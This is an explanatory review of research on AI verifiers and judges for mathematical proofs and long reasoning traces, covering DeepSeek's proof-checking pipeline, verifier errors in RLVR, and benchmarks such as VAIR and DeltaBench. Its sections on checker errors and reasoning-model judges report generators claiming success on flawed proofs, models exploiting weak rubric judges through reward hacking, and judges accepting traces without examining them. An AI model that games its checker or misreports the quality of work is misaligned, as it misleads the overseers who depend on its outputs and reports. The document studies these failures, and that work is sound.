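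This process replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figures. The method works if the verifier finds a fault at least occasionally. If each check has a 10% chance of catching a fault, 64 independent checks would all miss it only about once in 850 cases. If the verifier can't detect the fault at all, more checks don't help, and the flawed proof enters the training data labelled as perfect.

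### What the experts graded

DeepSeek's strongest results come from a search that alternates between writing and checking. It starts with 64 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of the analyses from its checks, and writes a revised proof for every pair. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
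|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench | Ahead of Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) on the basic set, competitive on the advanced set | Experts |
| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category | DeepSeek's verifier |
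| IMO Shortlist 2024 | Proofs improved over up to eight attempts | DeepSeek's verifier |

The expert grades show that the complete system writes valid proofs of hard problems. They also support the stopping rule, since the fully solved contest problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks. On the problems it didn't fully solve, the generator usually identified real faults in its own work.

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's generator had learned to write proofs that this kind of verifier approves and the other two models had not. This was also the only test of single attempts without search, so there is no expert-graded measure of how much training improved the generator's first drafts.

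### Checking in a separate pass

Shao and colleagues found that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to claim success, even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. The same generator could fix those flaws once someone pointed them out. The self-assessment reward was meant to correct the generator's tendency to claim success on flawed proofs.

Google DeepMind made a similar observation while building Aletheia, a research system with a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all based on Gemini. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the model was shown a finished solution without the reasoning that led to it, it recognized flaws it had overlooked while writing. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that training may encourage bluffing or that a long chain of thought may make a wrong conclusion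 look well supported.

Separate checking can help without any special training. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) used only prompts. A model writes a solution and improves it, then lists the solution's faults in a "bug report". An optional step removes mistaken criticisms from the report, much as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does. The model then revises the solution, and the cycle repeats until a solution passes five checks.

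This pipeline solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when they instead picked the best of 32 attempts. In an outside evaluation on a 2025 contest for university students, the pipeline raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%. Some of the gain may come from extra thinking time, because Gemini usually used up its thinking budget on the first draft. Still, these models must have been able to find many of their own errors, so DeepSeek's diagnosis does not apply equally to every model trained before its verifier.

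### Training or search?

The best evidence on the effect of training comes from *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026). Its model, SU-01, first had ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers, then a further stage in which a model graded whole proofs and the grades served as rewards. SU-01's score on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench rose from 25.2% to 38.1% with this further stage, while its score on problems with final answers hardly changed (77.2% to 77.5%). Checking and repairing proofs at test time then raised the proof score to 49.5%.

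On this test, training added about 13 points and search added about 11. The training stage also included practice at repairing proofs and repeated use of rare successes, so the judge's reward may not account for all 13 points. But the gain appeared where final-answer rewards are least useful, as we would expect if DeepSeek's argument is right.

The self-assessment reward may be less important. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that largely copied DeepSeek's rewards but set the weight on self-assessment to zero. It used separate verification instead, and accepted a proof only if all 16 checks gave it full marks. At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. This shows that a system can reach that level without rewarding the generator for assessing itself, though it isn't a controlled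 comparison.

### When the checker is wrong

A generator trained against a fixed checker earns the same reward for a correct proof as for a flawed one that the checker accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this makes the generator worse. Let *p* be the share of its responses that the checker accepts, and *q* the share of accepted responses that are flawed. If the checker never rejects correct work, then

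correct responses = *p* × (1 − *q*)

Suppose training raises the acceptance rate, *p*, from 50% to 70%, and the share of accepted responses that are wrong, *q*, from 10% to 40%. The reward rises by 20 points, but correct responses fall from 45% to 42%. Correctness falls whenever the loss from a higher share of errors outweighs the gain from more acceptances. The problem can also compound, because the more often the generator makes an error that the checker accepts, the more that error contributes to later updates.

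Moya and colleagues prove that if the checker is the only source of feedback, the training record looks the same whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are flawed. More checks by the same checker can't distinguish these cases, but outside audits of some accepted responses can. In an experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on such audits reversed the trend.

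DeepSeek retrains its verifier on new proofs each round, which should remove errors that the verifier catches only some of the time. But in the last two rounds, the new labels came from the verifier's own analyses and the meta-verifier's reviews, so an error that both consistently missed would remain unless the experts who spot-checked the labels caught it.

How much a model learns to exploit its checker seems to depend on how good the checker is. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to answer medical and science questions from a judge that scored each response against a list of criteria. When the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, the training reward rose sharply, while scores from a panel of reference judges improved much less and then leveled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two scores rose together, but the panel still rejected 15–28%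 of the criteria that the judge had newly credited. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small proof-writing model trained with a Gemini 3 Pro grader. A person who read some of its proofs found no clear sign that it was exploiting the grader, although the grader was occasionally a little generous.

NVIDIA's IMO results show that a second automatic grader may not expose such errors. The system's own verifier and a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterward both estimated the system's score at about 32 points. In what Moshkov and colleagues call a shared blind spot, both gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders awarded one point each.

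### What a step checker can guarantee

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a checker that judges each step of a solution as the generator writes it. If the checker rejects a step, the generator tries again. If too many tries fail, the system answers "I don't know".

Suppose a generator has a 50% chance of getting each step right, given that the earlier ones are right. It will complete a ten-step solution correctly about once in a thousand attempts. With a perfect checker and up to 14 tries per step, it will almost always succeed.

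With an imperfect checker, the two kinds of error have different consequences. Let *ε*ₛ be the chance that the checker makes a false acceptance while working on a problem, and *ε*꜀ the chance of a false rejection. Let *γ* be the share of problems on which the generator has a reasonable chance at every step, and *δ* a small allowance for bad luck. The theorem gives these limits:

chance of a wrong solution ≤ *ε*ₛ

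chance of "I don't know" ≤ (1 − *γ*) + *ε*꜀ + *ε*ₛ + *δ*

If *γ* is 90%, *ε*ₛ is 2%, *ε*꜀ is 5% and *δ* is 1%, the system gives a wrong solution at most 2% of the time and no solution at most 18% of the time. False rejections waste time and leave some problems unanswered, but only false acceptances let wrong solutions through. That favors strict rules such as requiring 64 passes.

But a strict checker is harder to train. If one of 1,000 possible rules for judging steps is correct, a learner that may wrongly accept or wrongly reject steps can find it after about 10 mistakes, while one that must never accept a bad step may need 999. Balcan and colleagues also prove that a checker sometimes has to train on work produced in response to its own verdicts, because after a false rejection the generator may try something that never appears in examples guided by a perfect checker. This supports DeepSeek's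 practice of retraining the verifier on new proofs, although the theory assumes that an expert supplies correct labels and that each step can be judged from the steps before it.

The limit on wrong solutions is a share of all problems attempted, including those the system declines to answer. If a system solves only 1% of a set of problems and gives wrong solutions to 2%, two thirds of its answers are wrong. Aletheia's results show how much this matters on harder problems. On the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, it answered 29 of 30 problems and scored 96% on those. In December 2025, an earlier version attempted 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open, and returned 212 answers that its verifier considered potentially correct. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem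 as intended.

Newer versions of Aletheia did better on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had not yet been published. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report two runs, which both answered the same six problems and declined the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged 9 of the 12 answers correct, including at least one for each of the six problems. *QED* (2026) describes another system with a separate prover and verifier. Its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs for research problems, and experts agreed with all 17. That is encouraging, but with so few proofs, the true error rate among accepted proofs could plausibly be as high as about 16%.

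## Do reasoning models check the argument or only the answer?

Reasoning models check both, but they are much more likely to accept a flawed argument if its final answer is right. The most direct test uses mathematical solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so a judge that only re-solves the problem and compares answers will usually accept them. OpenAI's o1 rejected a quarter of these solutions, and the best model tested in 2026 rejected five sixths. Some of the misses are disagreements about what counts as a flaw, but another experiment shows that judges drop objections to real errors when they believe the answer is right.

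### Right answers with flawed reasoning

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built VAIR, a dataset of 1,001 solutions with a valid answer but invalid reasoning. They took correct solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench and introduced one of four kinds of flaw into each.

In one problem, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. The flawed solution goes from 40 miles remaining after the first stop to the answer, 25 miles, without showing the step 40 − 15 = 25. The table shows this flaw and how the other three could look in the same problem.

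| Flaw | Example | Items in VAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | "60 − 20 = 40 miles remain, so he rode 25 miles." | 228 |
| Missing premise | The question no longer mentions the 15 miles, but the solution still subtracts them. | 258 |
| Shuffled steps | "40 − 15 = 25 miles. 60 − 20 = 40 miles remain." | 259 |
| Circular argument | "He rode 25 miles, because 25 is the only distance that fits the trip." | 256 |

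Judges graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as a rejection. The prompt included a rubric and six graded examples, one of which was a solution with its steps in reverse order that received 1 point.

Two control sets of 861 solutions each tested whether the judges could grade ordinary work. One contained the original correct solutions, and the other contained solutions written by Gemini 3 Flash with bad reasoning and a wrong answer. The nine reasoning models accepted 90.5–96.6% of the correct solutions and rejected at least 97.4% of those with wrong answers. A judge that only compares answers would also do well on both sets.

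The second control is an imperfect match for VAIR because its solutions contain errors such as bad arithmetic and wrong formulas, which are easier to call mistakes than a missing or misplaced step. Some of the difference between the two sets may therefore come from the kind of flaw rather than the final answer.

### Models compared with people

Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 adults in the United States. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions to other problems, using the same rubric as the models. The last column of the table combines the rates of rejecting VAIR solutions and accepting correct ones, corrected for chance. The models' corrected scores are ranges because they use the lowest and highest acceptance rates among the nine models.

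| Judge | Problems solved | VAIR solutions rejected | Judging, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 74.5% | 58% |
| o1 | at least 94.7% | 25.2% | 16–22% |
| GPT 5 | at least 94.7% | 51.6% | 42–48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | at least 94.7% | 53.7% | 44–50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | at least 94.7% | 78.9% | 69–76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | at least 94.7% | 83.4% | 74–80% |

All of these models could solve nearly all the problems, so improvement at solving them can't explain much of the rise from o1 to Claude Fable 5. The newer models must have become better at checking the argument, or at least at applying the rubric.

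Sun and colleagues emphasize that people did only 6 points worse at rejecting VAIR solutions than at solving problems. But people also rejected 17% of the correct solutions, and a strict grader will catch more flaws. After correction for chance, people scored 23 points lower at judging than at solving. Fable 5's gap was about the same, at 15 to 26 points, while the gaps for o1, GPT 5 and R1 were much larger.

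The comparison also favors people because they saw only grade-school problems. About half of the models' VAIR items came from the harder MATH problems, on which the models judged less well. People did little better than chance at noticing missing steps, which were also the hardest flaw for the models to notice.

People spent less time grading than solving, while the models used more tokens to judge VAIR solutions than to solve the problems. The models all ran at high effort, so too little reasoning alone does not explain why they missed the flaws.

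### What judges write

Sun and colleagues attribute many of the failures to an answer confirmation bias, in which a model works out the right answer, finds the same answer in the solution, and then misses or dismisses the flaws in the argument.

They first looked for this bias in the judges' chains of thought. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled whether each judge began by solving the problem or went through the solution line by line, and whether it missed, excused or penalized the flaw. Judges often solved the problem first and then missed or excused the flaw. But going line by line didn't always help. When DeepSeek-R1 judged the bike-trip solution this way, it noted that the 15 miles never appeared. It still gave full marks, reasoning that the student had "internally used" the number.

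The labels are rough. On 100 chains that the researchers also labeled by hand, Haiku's labels matched theirs about three quarters of the time. Haiku labeled the judge as having solved the problem first in 47 cases, compared with 38 in the human labels. Its instructions also included failing to examine the student's steps in the definition of this method, so the label partly mixes how a judge worked with how well it did. For closed models, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning.

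A chain of thought may also misrepresent how the model reached its verdict. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says this text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model. The small verifier that Zhou and colleagues studied seemed to lean toward a verdict before writing its check, and it sometimes justified a rejection by treating matters of style as reasoning errors.

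### What the activations contain

The second kind of evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. Sun and colleagues trained probes on four open models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters to predict whether a solution's reasoning was valid. The training examples were correct solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected.

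For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was 89% accurate on new examples of these two types, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. The team also took readings at ten points during the model's reasoning. For these flawed solutions, the probe's estimated probability that the reasoning was valid started near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict.

This pattern could mean that a right answer distorts how the model represents the argument, or that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the argument's validity. The second explanation is possible because the model accepted every valid solution in the training examples and rejected every invalid one. A probe that had learned to predict the verdict would classify any accepted solution as valid.

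To address this, the team trained another probe that also saw flawed solutions the model had accepted. It still did little better than chance on such solutions for GPT-oss-20B. However, results for each kind of flaw, from a probe trained on the same three groups, tell a different story:

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B, verdicts | GPT-oss-20B, probe | Qwen3-235B, verdicts | Qwen3-235B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
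| Circular argument | 93.7% | 97.3% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

GPT-oss-20B accepted 77% of the shuffled solutions, but the probe flagged 84% of them as flawed, which must include at least 79% of those the model accepted. This suggests that the activations do distinguish shuffled solutions from valid ones, and that the model probably detects the disorder but doesn't treat it as a reason to reject the solution. With missing premises, the probes did little better than the models' verdicts, so the models may often fail to detect the flaw at all.

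### Changing the answer

Probes can't show that the right answer causes the false acceptance, so Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They took flawed solutions that the judge had accepted, added 1 to each final answer, and recorded the judge's activations at that position. They then ran the judge on the original solutions, replacing its activations at the final answer with the recorded ones.

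Patching every layer changed the verdict to "incorrect" in 81% of cases for Qwen3-0.6B, 52% for Qwen3-4B and 56% for GPT-oss-20B. For Qwen3-235B, the figure was 40–46%, depending on the flaw. Patching only the layer where the probe worked best changed between 14% and 47% of the three smaller models' verdicts.

These results show that the answer affects the verdict, but patching every layer is much like showing the judge a wrong answer, which is a good reason to reject a solution. In one example, the right answer began with 21*a*⁵ and the patched one with 22*a*⁵. Before patching, GPT-oss-20B accepted the circular argument for the original answer. After patching, it rejected the solution because the coefficient was wrong, and its quoted reasoning still contained no objection to the circular argument.

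A better test would keep the flawed argument the same and change only whether the judge believes the answer is correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) did this with 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. Three leading models had written the solutions, and no one had planted errors in them. Physicists and language models identified the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements.

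The experiment used 82 solutions, each with a false step and a wrong final answer. Seven models judged each solution under three conditions: with no reference answer, with the true answer, and with the solution's own wrong answer labeled as correct. The false label lowered the share of solutions the models rejected by 66 percentage points compared with the true answer, and by 39 points compared with no answer.

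Without a reference answer, judges found the exact first error in 177 cases. They accepted the solution in only two of those cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the false label. Judges therefore withdrew correct objections to specific steps because the false label led them to treat the conclusion as right.

Conversely, giving judges a wrong reference answer for a sound solution raised their rejection rate by 58 points. In 83% of the new rejections, the judges blamed a step in the argument rather than the conclusion.

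Better judges were no less susceptible to the false label. Fable 5 rejected 83% of the flawed solutions with no reference answer, but only 19% with the false label. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate fell from 84% to 27%.

Relying on a trusted answer is partly reasonable. About 45% of all the solutions contained an error, but only 16% of those with right answers did, so a judge should rate an error as less likely when the solution's answer matches the trusted one. A match is also some evidence that an apparent error is not real. But reference answers can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty ones for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

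Judges in this experiment were told which answer was right, while judges of VAIR solutions had to work it out. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a judge can miss an error when it treats the answer as correct, but only indirect evidence that judges on VAIR miss errors because of answers they worked out themselves.

### Does every VAIR solution contain a flaw?

Whether a shuffled solution is invalid depends on what the judge is supposed to assess. A solution with all its steps in the wrong order is badly written, but a reader can put them back in order and check that each one follows. GPT-5.4 did roughly this with a problem about watching a long television show. It described the order as "somewhat scrambled", found no real logical flaw, and gave full marks. Giving full marks breaks the rubric, but it isn't clearly a failure to check the argument.

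Judges can also rely too much on the usual order of steps. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested step checking on linear equations and found that models that did well on standard solutions often failed on valid but unusual ones. Training a judge to reject anything out of order could make this worse.

Missing steps raise a similar question, because every written solution leaves something out. Most teachers would probably take off a mark for the missing subtraction in the bike-trip solution, but some would not. Models also fill in gaps that invalidate an argument, as they did when they silently repaired proofs. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution draws a conclusion without citing the rule it needs. A formal checker rejects the step, but the model judges accept it.

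Graders could reasonably disagree about even some circular arguments. One is a solution to a problem in which Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution justifies its answer of 20 trucks with invented principles, but it also includes a correct check that 20 and its double add up to 60. GPT 6 Astra gave full marks because of this check, although it also credited the student with an equation that the student had not written.

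The open models reject a larger share of VAIR solutions when the disputed items are excluded. Weighted by the number of items of each kind, the overall rejection rate is about 57% for GPT-oss-20B and about 66% for Qwen3-235B. Excluding the shuffled items raises these rates to 69% and 71%, and also excluding the items with missing steps raises them to 81% and 87%. Most of the misses, but not all, therefore involve flaws that a reasonable grader might excuse.

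The missing-premise items have a different weakness. These problems have no solution without the premise, so a judge that re-solves them independently should find the flaw. A judge that accepts a solution to one of these items has probably taken the missing fact from that solution and failed to compare the argument with the question.

### Mistakes that nobody planted

Studies of naturally occurring mistakes avoid some of these disputes. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) used 20,964 real student responses to 15 mathematics questions. One student worked out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and making the result negative, because the question contained negatives. This gives the right answer, −3, but the same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

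Gemini 3 Flash detected 84% of 61 responses that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and it accepted 94% of the sound ones. With a larger thinking budget, its average accuracy across the three types of response fell slightly, from 87.6% to 86.2%. Only 1.6% of responses had flawed reasoning behind a right answer, so even this judge would raise about four false alarms for each real case.

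In the same study, Gemini judged 400 model-written solutions from PRM800K with human-labeled errors. Half of these solutions had right answers. The table compares the results with those for VAIR and for the physics solutions, 24 of which have a right answer and a false step. The physics figures are averages over eight judges, calculated from the published rates.

| Test | Flawed solutions rejected, right answer | Flawed solutions rejected, wrong answer |
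|---|---|---|
| VAIR, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 99.9% |
| PRM800K, Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 93.5% |
| Physics, no reference answer | 52% | 65% |
| Physics, true reference answer | 44% | 95% |

In every test, judges missed more flaws behind right answers than behind wrong ones, but the gap was smaller for natural errors when the judges had no reference answer. On the physics questions, the gap was probably smaller because many judges couldn't work out the answer themselves, so they didn't notice when a solution's answer was wrong. When given the true answer, the judges caught nearly all the solutions with wrong answers but no more of the flawed solutions with right answers. The fall from 52% to 44% is based on 24 solutions, too few to establish a real decline.

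Most of the errors in those 24 solutions were also minor. Eight were in exploratory work or were later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors that didn't affect the answer. Only two solutions had a serious failure in the main argument.

Giving a judge the answer key can make it look much better at checking reasoning than it is. In the physics study, a program that only compared final answers with the key would have a balanced accuracy of 89%, higher than the 80% average of judges given the same key. But the program would miss all 24 flawed arguments that reached the right answer.

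### Is final-answer training the cause?

Sun and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training that rewards right answers regardless of the reasoning. This is plausible, but they didn't compare models trained in different ways, and all nine of their main judges were reasoning models.

Other results suggest that final-answer training is at most part of the cause. In the physics experiment, the false label also made two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, accept more flawed solutions. In the study of student work, two small classifiers trained on expert labels caught under 58% of the flawed explanations with right answers, but at least 98% of the responses with wrong answers. These classifiers had no training in solving problems. In their training data, a right answer nearly always came with sound reasoning, so they could score well by judging only the answer.

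Process reward models also failed on VAIR, although they are trained to judge steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 68% of the VAIR solutions and accepted 79% of the correct ones, which gives a chance-corrected score of 47%, about the same as GPT 5's. Like the other judges, it did well on circular arguments (91%) and badly on missing steps (49%).

Sun and colleagues offer two explanations. Reward models may give too little weight to whether a step follows from the earlier ones. Automatic labels that depend on reaching the right answer, like Math-Shepherd's, may also mark steps that leave gaps as correct too often, because a strong model can repair the gaps as it continues.

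These models may also be lenient for reasons unrelated to the final answer. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) found that the same Qwen model judged 91% of correct steps accurately but only 43% of wrong ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces part of this leniency to training data in which correct steps outnumber wrong ones, even in solutions that fail.

Long reasoning does not always strengthen confirmation bias, either. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new information contradicts it. In one task, Qwen3-32B was 67 points less accurate when the new information contradicted its conclusion than when the information supported it. With extended reasoning, the gap fell to less than 1 point. Revising a belief is different from grading an argument, but the result makes it less likely that long reasoning itself is the problem.

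### Can instructions or training reduce the bias?

Warnings don't remove the bias. In some tests on open models, Sun and colleagues told the judge to reject any solution with gaps or invalid steps, even if the answer was right, and the models still accepted many VAIR solutions. Yeadon and colleagues also warned judges that a correct answer doesn't imply sound reasoning.

*The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) uses a rubric that marks the answer and the method separately and lets the judge say that an explanation is too brief to assess. Gemma 4 26B found 84% of the 61 hidden misconceptions and asked for clarification on most of the rest, but it also wrongly reported a misconception in 18% of sound responses. Removing the marking scheme from the prompt raised that figure to 25% and left detection unchanged, so the scheme helped the model only in recognizing sound reasoning.

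Another idea is to hide the candidate's answer so that it can't influence the judge. This may do little on easy problems, where the judge can find the answer itself. In tests on medical images in *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answered again without seeing an earlier wrong answer. Of the new answers, 79% were compatible with the original error, so seeing the earlier answer was apparently not the main cause of those mistakes.

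Training looks more promising, but the evidence is still limited. *Beyond the Answer Key* found that fine-tuning made some models better at judging unusual solutions, though the benefit varied by model. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses the faulty labels by having a model check how a solution continues and relabel a step as wrong if later reasoning had to repair it, even when the final answer is right.

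## Can reasoning models find the errors in long reasoning traces?

Reasoning models find some of the errors in long reasoning traces, but they miss many and raise many false alarms. In the first large test, from February 2025, early reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning models. Newer models score higher, yet when researchers repeated that test in 2026, GPT-5.4 was only moderately better than guessing. The task is hard partly because people disagree about what counts as an error.

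### How a trace differs from a finished solution

A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens and include guesses, abandoned attempts, repeated checks and mistakes that the model later corrects. In a finished solution, by contrast, every step is supposed to be part of the argument.

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 60 that are divisible by 4 or 6. The right answer is 20, and its trace might look like this:

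| Section | What the model writes | Is it wrong? | Does it affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "There are 15 multiples of 4 and 10 multiples of 6, so 25 in all." | Yes, it counts some numbers twice | No, section 5 fixes it |
| 2 | "That leaves 60 − 25 = 35 other numbers." | The subtraction is right, but 25 is wrong | No |
| 3 | "Wait, I counted the multiples of 24 twice. There are 2, so 23." | Yes, it should be the multiples of 12 | No, section 5 fixes it |
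| 4 | "I could list every number, but that would take too long." | No | No |
| 5 | "The numbers I counted twice are 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60, so 25 − 5 = 20." | No | Yes, it gives the right answer |
| 6 | "That seems plausible, since 20 is a quarter of 60." | Yes, it is a third | No |

Three sections contain a plain mistake, but the answer is still right. If the model had stopped after section 3, the mistake in that section would have made the answer wrong. Whether an error matters can therefore depend on what the model writes afterward, and the first error in a trace may be one that the model later fixed.

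Researchers have proposed different rules for such cases. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a step that builds on a mistake as also wrong, and a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach as right, so section 2 would be wrong and section 5 right. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead suggests judging the current state of the argument, from which the model can remove bad steps. By that standard, the argument is sound again at section 5.

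### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, the first benchmark for this task. It has 1,236 traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, averaging 4,418 tokens. Almost half are about mathematics, and the rest cover programming, science and general reasoning. The team used automatic checks to pick traces that probably contained errors. GPT-4 divided each trace into sections, 16 on average, and people with graduate degrees labeled every section.

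A judge has to list all the flawed sections in a trace. Its score for that trace is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sections that are flawed) and recall (the share of flawed sections that it flags). If a trace has three flawed sections and the judge flags four sections, two of them correctly, its precision is 50%, its recall is 67% and its score is 57. The final score is the average over all traces.

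| Judge | Recall | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 27.3 |
| o1-preview | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| o1-mini | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |

R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model and scored about a point apart, so R1's reasoning training seems to have made little difference here. GPT-4-turbo scored higher than GPT-4o mostly by finding more of the flawed sections, since its precision was only 5 points higher. Most judges were best at finding calculation errors and worst at recognizing a bad choice of strategy.

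Scores fell as traces got longer. R1 and GPT-4o did fairly well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and much worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000. The scores of process reward models varied less with length, probably because these models judge one section at a time, but they were low at every length. Length may not be the only cause of the decline, since longer traces tend to come from harder problems.

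### Why did o1-mini do so badly?

o1-mini was far ahead of GPT-4o on ProcessBench, but on DeltaBench it was 11 points behind. One difference is that DeltaBench asks for every error instead of only the first. He and colleagues also measured how often some of the judges found the first error, and the order barely changed: GPT-4-turbo found it in 57% of traces, GPT-4o in 37% and R1 in 30%. Having to list every error therefore doesn't explain R1's low score. There is no such figure for o1-mini.

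Length alone doesn't explain the reversal either. Every judge read the same traces, so length would have to hurt reasoning models more than ordinary ones, but both R1 and GPT-4o got worse on longer traces.

There is better evidence that reasoning models often didn't do the task they were given. When He and colleagues sorted the judges' failures by cause, they found small models trained on R1's outputs tended to answer the original question instead of judging the trace. R1 and o1-preview also ignored instructions at times, and o1-preview often assumed a trace was correct without examining it. Khalifa and colleagues saw similar failures in reasoning models before fine-tuning them as judges.

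Such leniency lowers a judge's score on DeltaBench, which gives no credit for flagging nothing in a flawed trace. On ProcessBench, o1-mini was very good at accepting correct solutions, which counted as much as finding errors. This strength hardly affects DeltaBench scores because few of the benchmark's traces are error-free.

The labels may also have lowered some scores. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which reran the benchmark, notes that DeltaBench's scoring program counts any section labeled not useful as an error, even if it contains no mistake. Section 4 of the counting example might be such a section. A judge that flags only real mistakes would lose points, as would one that ignores mistakes the model later corrected. Neither team reports separate results for useless sections or corrected errors, so we can't tell how much either affected the scores.

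The most likely explanation is that the models ignored instructions and judged leniently, and that the score penalizes leniency. DeltaBench shows that early reasoning models, given a simple prompt, found no more errors in long traces than ordinary models did, but it is much weaker evidence that they were less able to find errors.

### Newer models on long traces

Wang and colleagues tested newer reasoning models on both DeltaBench and the short solutions in Hard2Verify, using a more detailed prompt and high reasoning effort. Their main measure, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed steps that a judge flags and the share of sound steps that it does not flag, so a judge that flipped a coin for each step would score about 50.

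| Judge | Hard2Verify, balanced F1 | DeltaBench, balanced F1 | DeltaBench, balanced accuracy | DeltaBench, original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (best of three) | 69.3 | 55.7 | 60.5 | 39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 58.4 | 59.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 47.2 |
| Three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, after discussion | 82.3 | 61.5 | 61.6 | 47.9 |

GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4-turbo's original score by 6 points, although some of that gain may come from the new prompt. Corrected for chance, its balanced accuracy was only 24%. It flagged 62.5% of the sections labeled as flawed but also about 39% of the others. Since flawed sections are rare, only 17% of its flags were correct.

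The four judges' balanced accuracies were within 2 points of each other, so their original scores differed mainly because some judges flagged more sections than others. This also explains most of the benefit of discussion among the three copies, which raised the original score by 8 points but balanced accuracy by only about 1.

Every judge did much worse on DeltaBench than on Hard2Verify. The length of the traces is one plausible reason, but the "not useful" labels probably contribute too. Wang and colleagues also told judges to flag any step that builds on an earlier error, so one false alarm can lead to many. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) tested another system for finding errors in traces and found that 44% of its false alarms spread from an earlier one.

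Models do better at finding planted errors, except for errors of logic. In *ReasoningLens*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 insert errors into clean traces and checked the resulting 130 examples by hand. They tested an auditing system that reads a trace piece by piece and can use outside tools. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its model, the system had an overall F1 score of 82 but found only 48% of the logical errors. With the older Qwen3-32B, it found 26% of them. The overall scores were higher because the test also included unsafe content and needless repetition, which the system detected easily.

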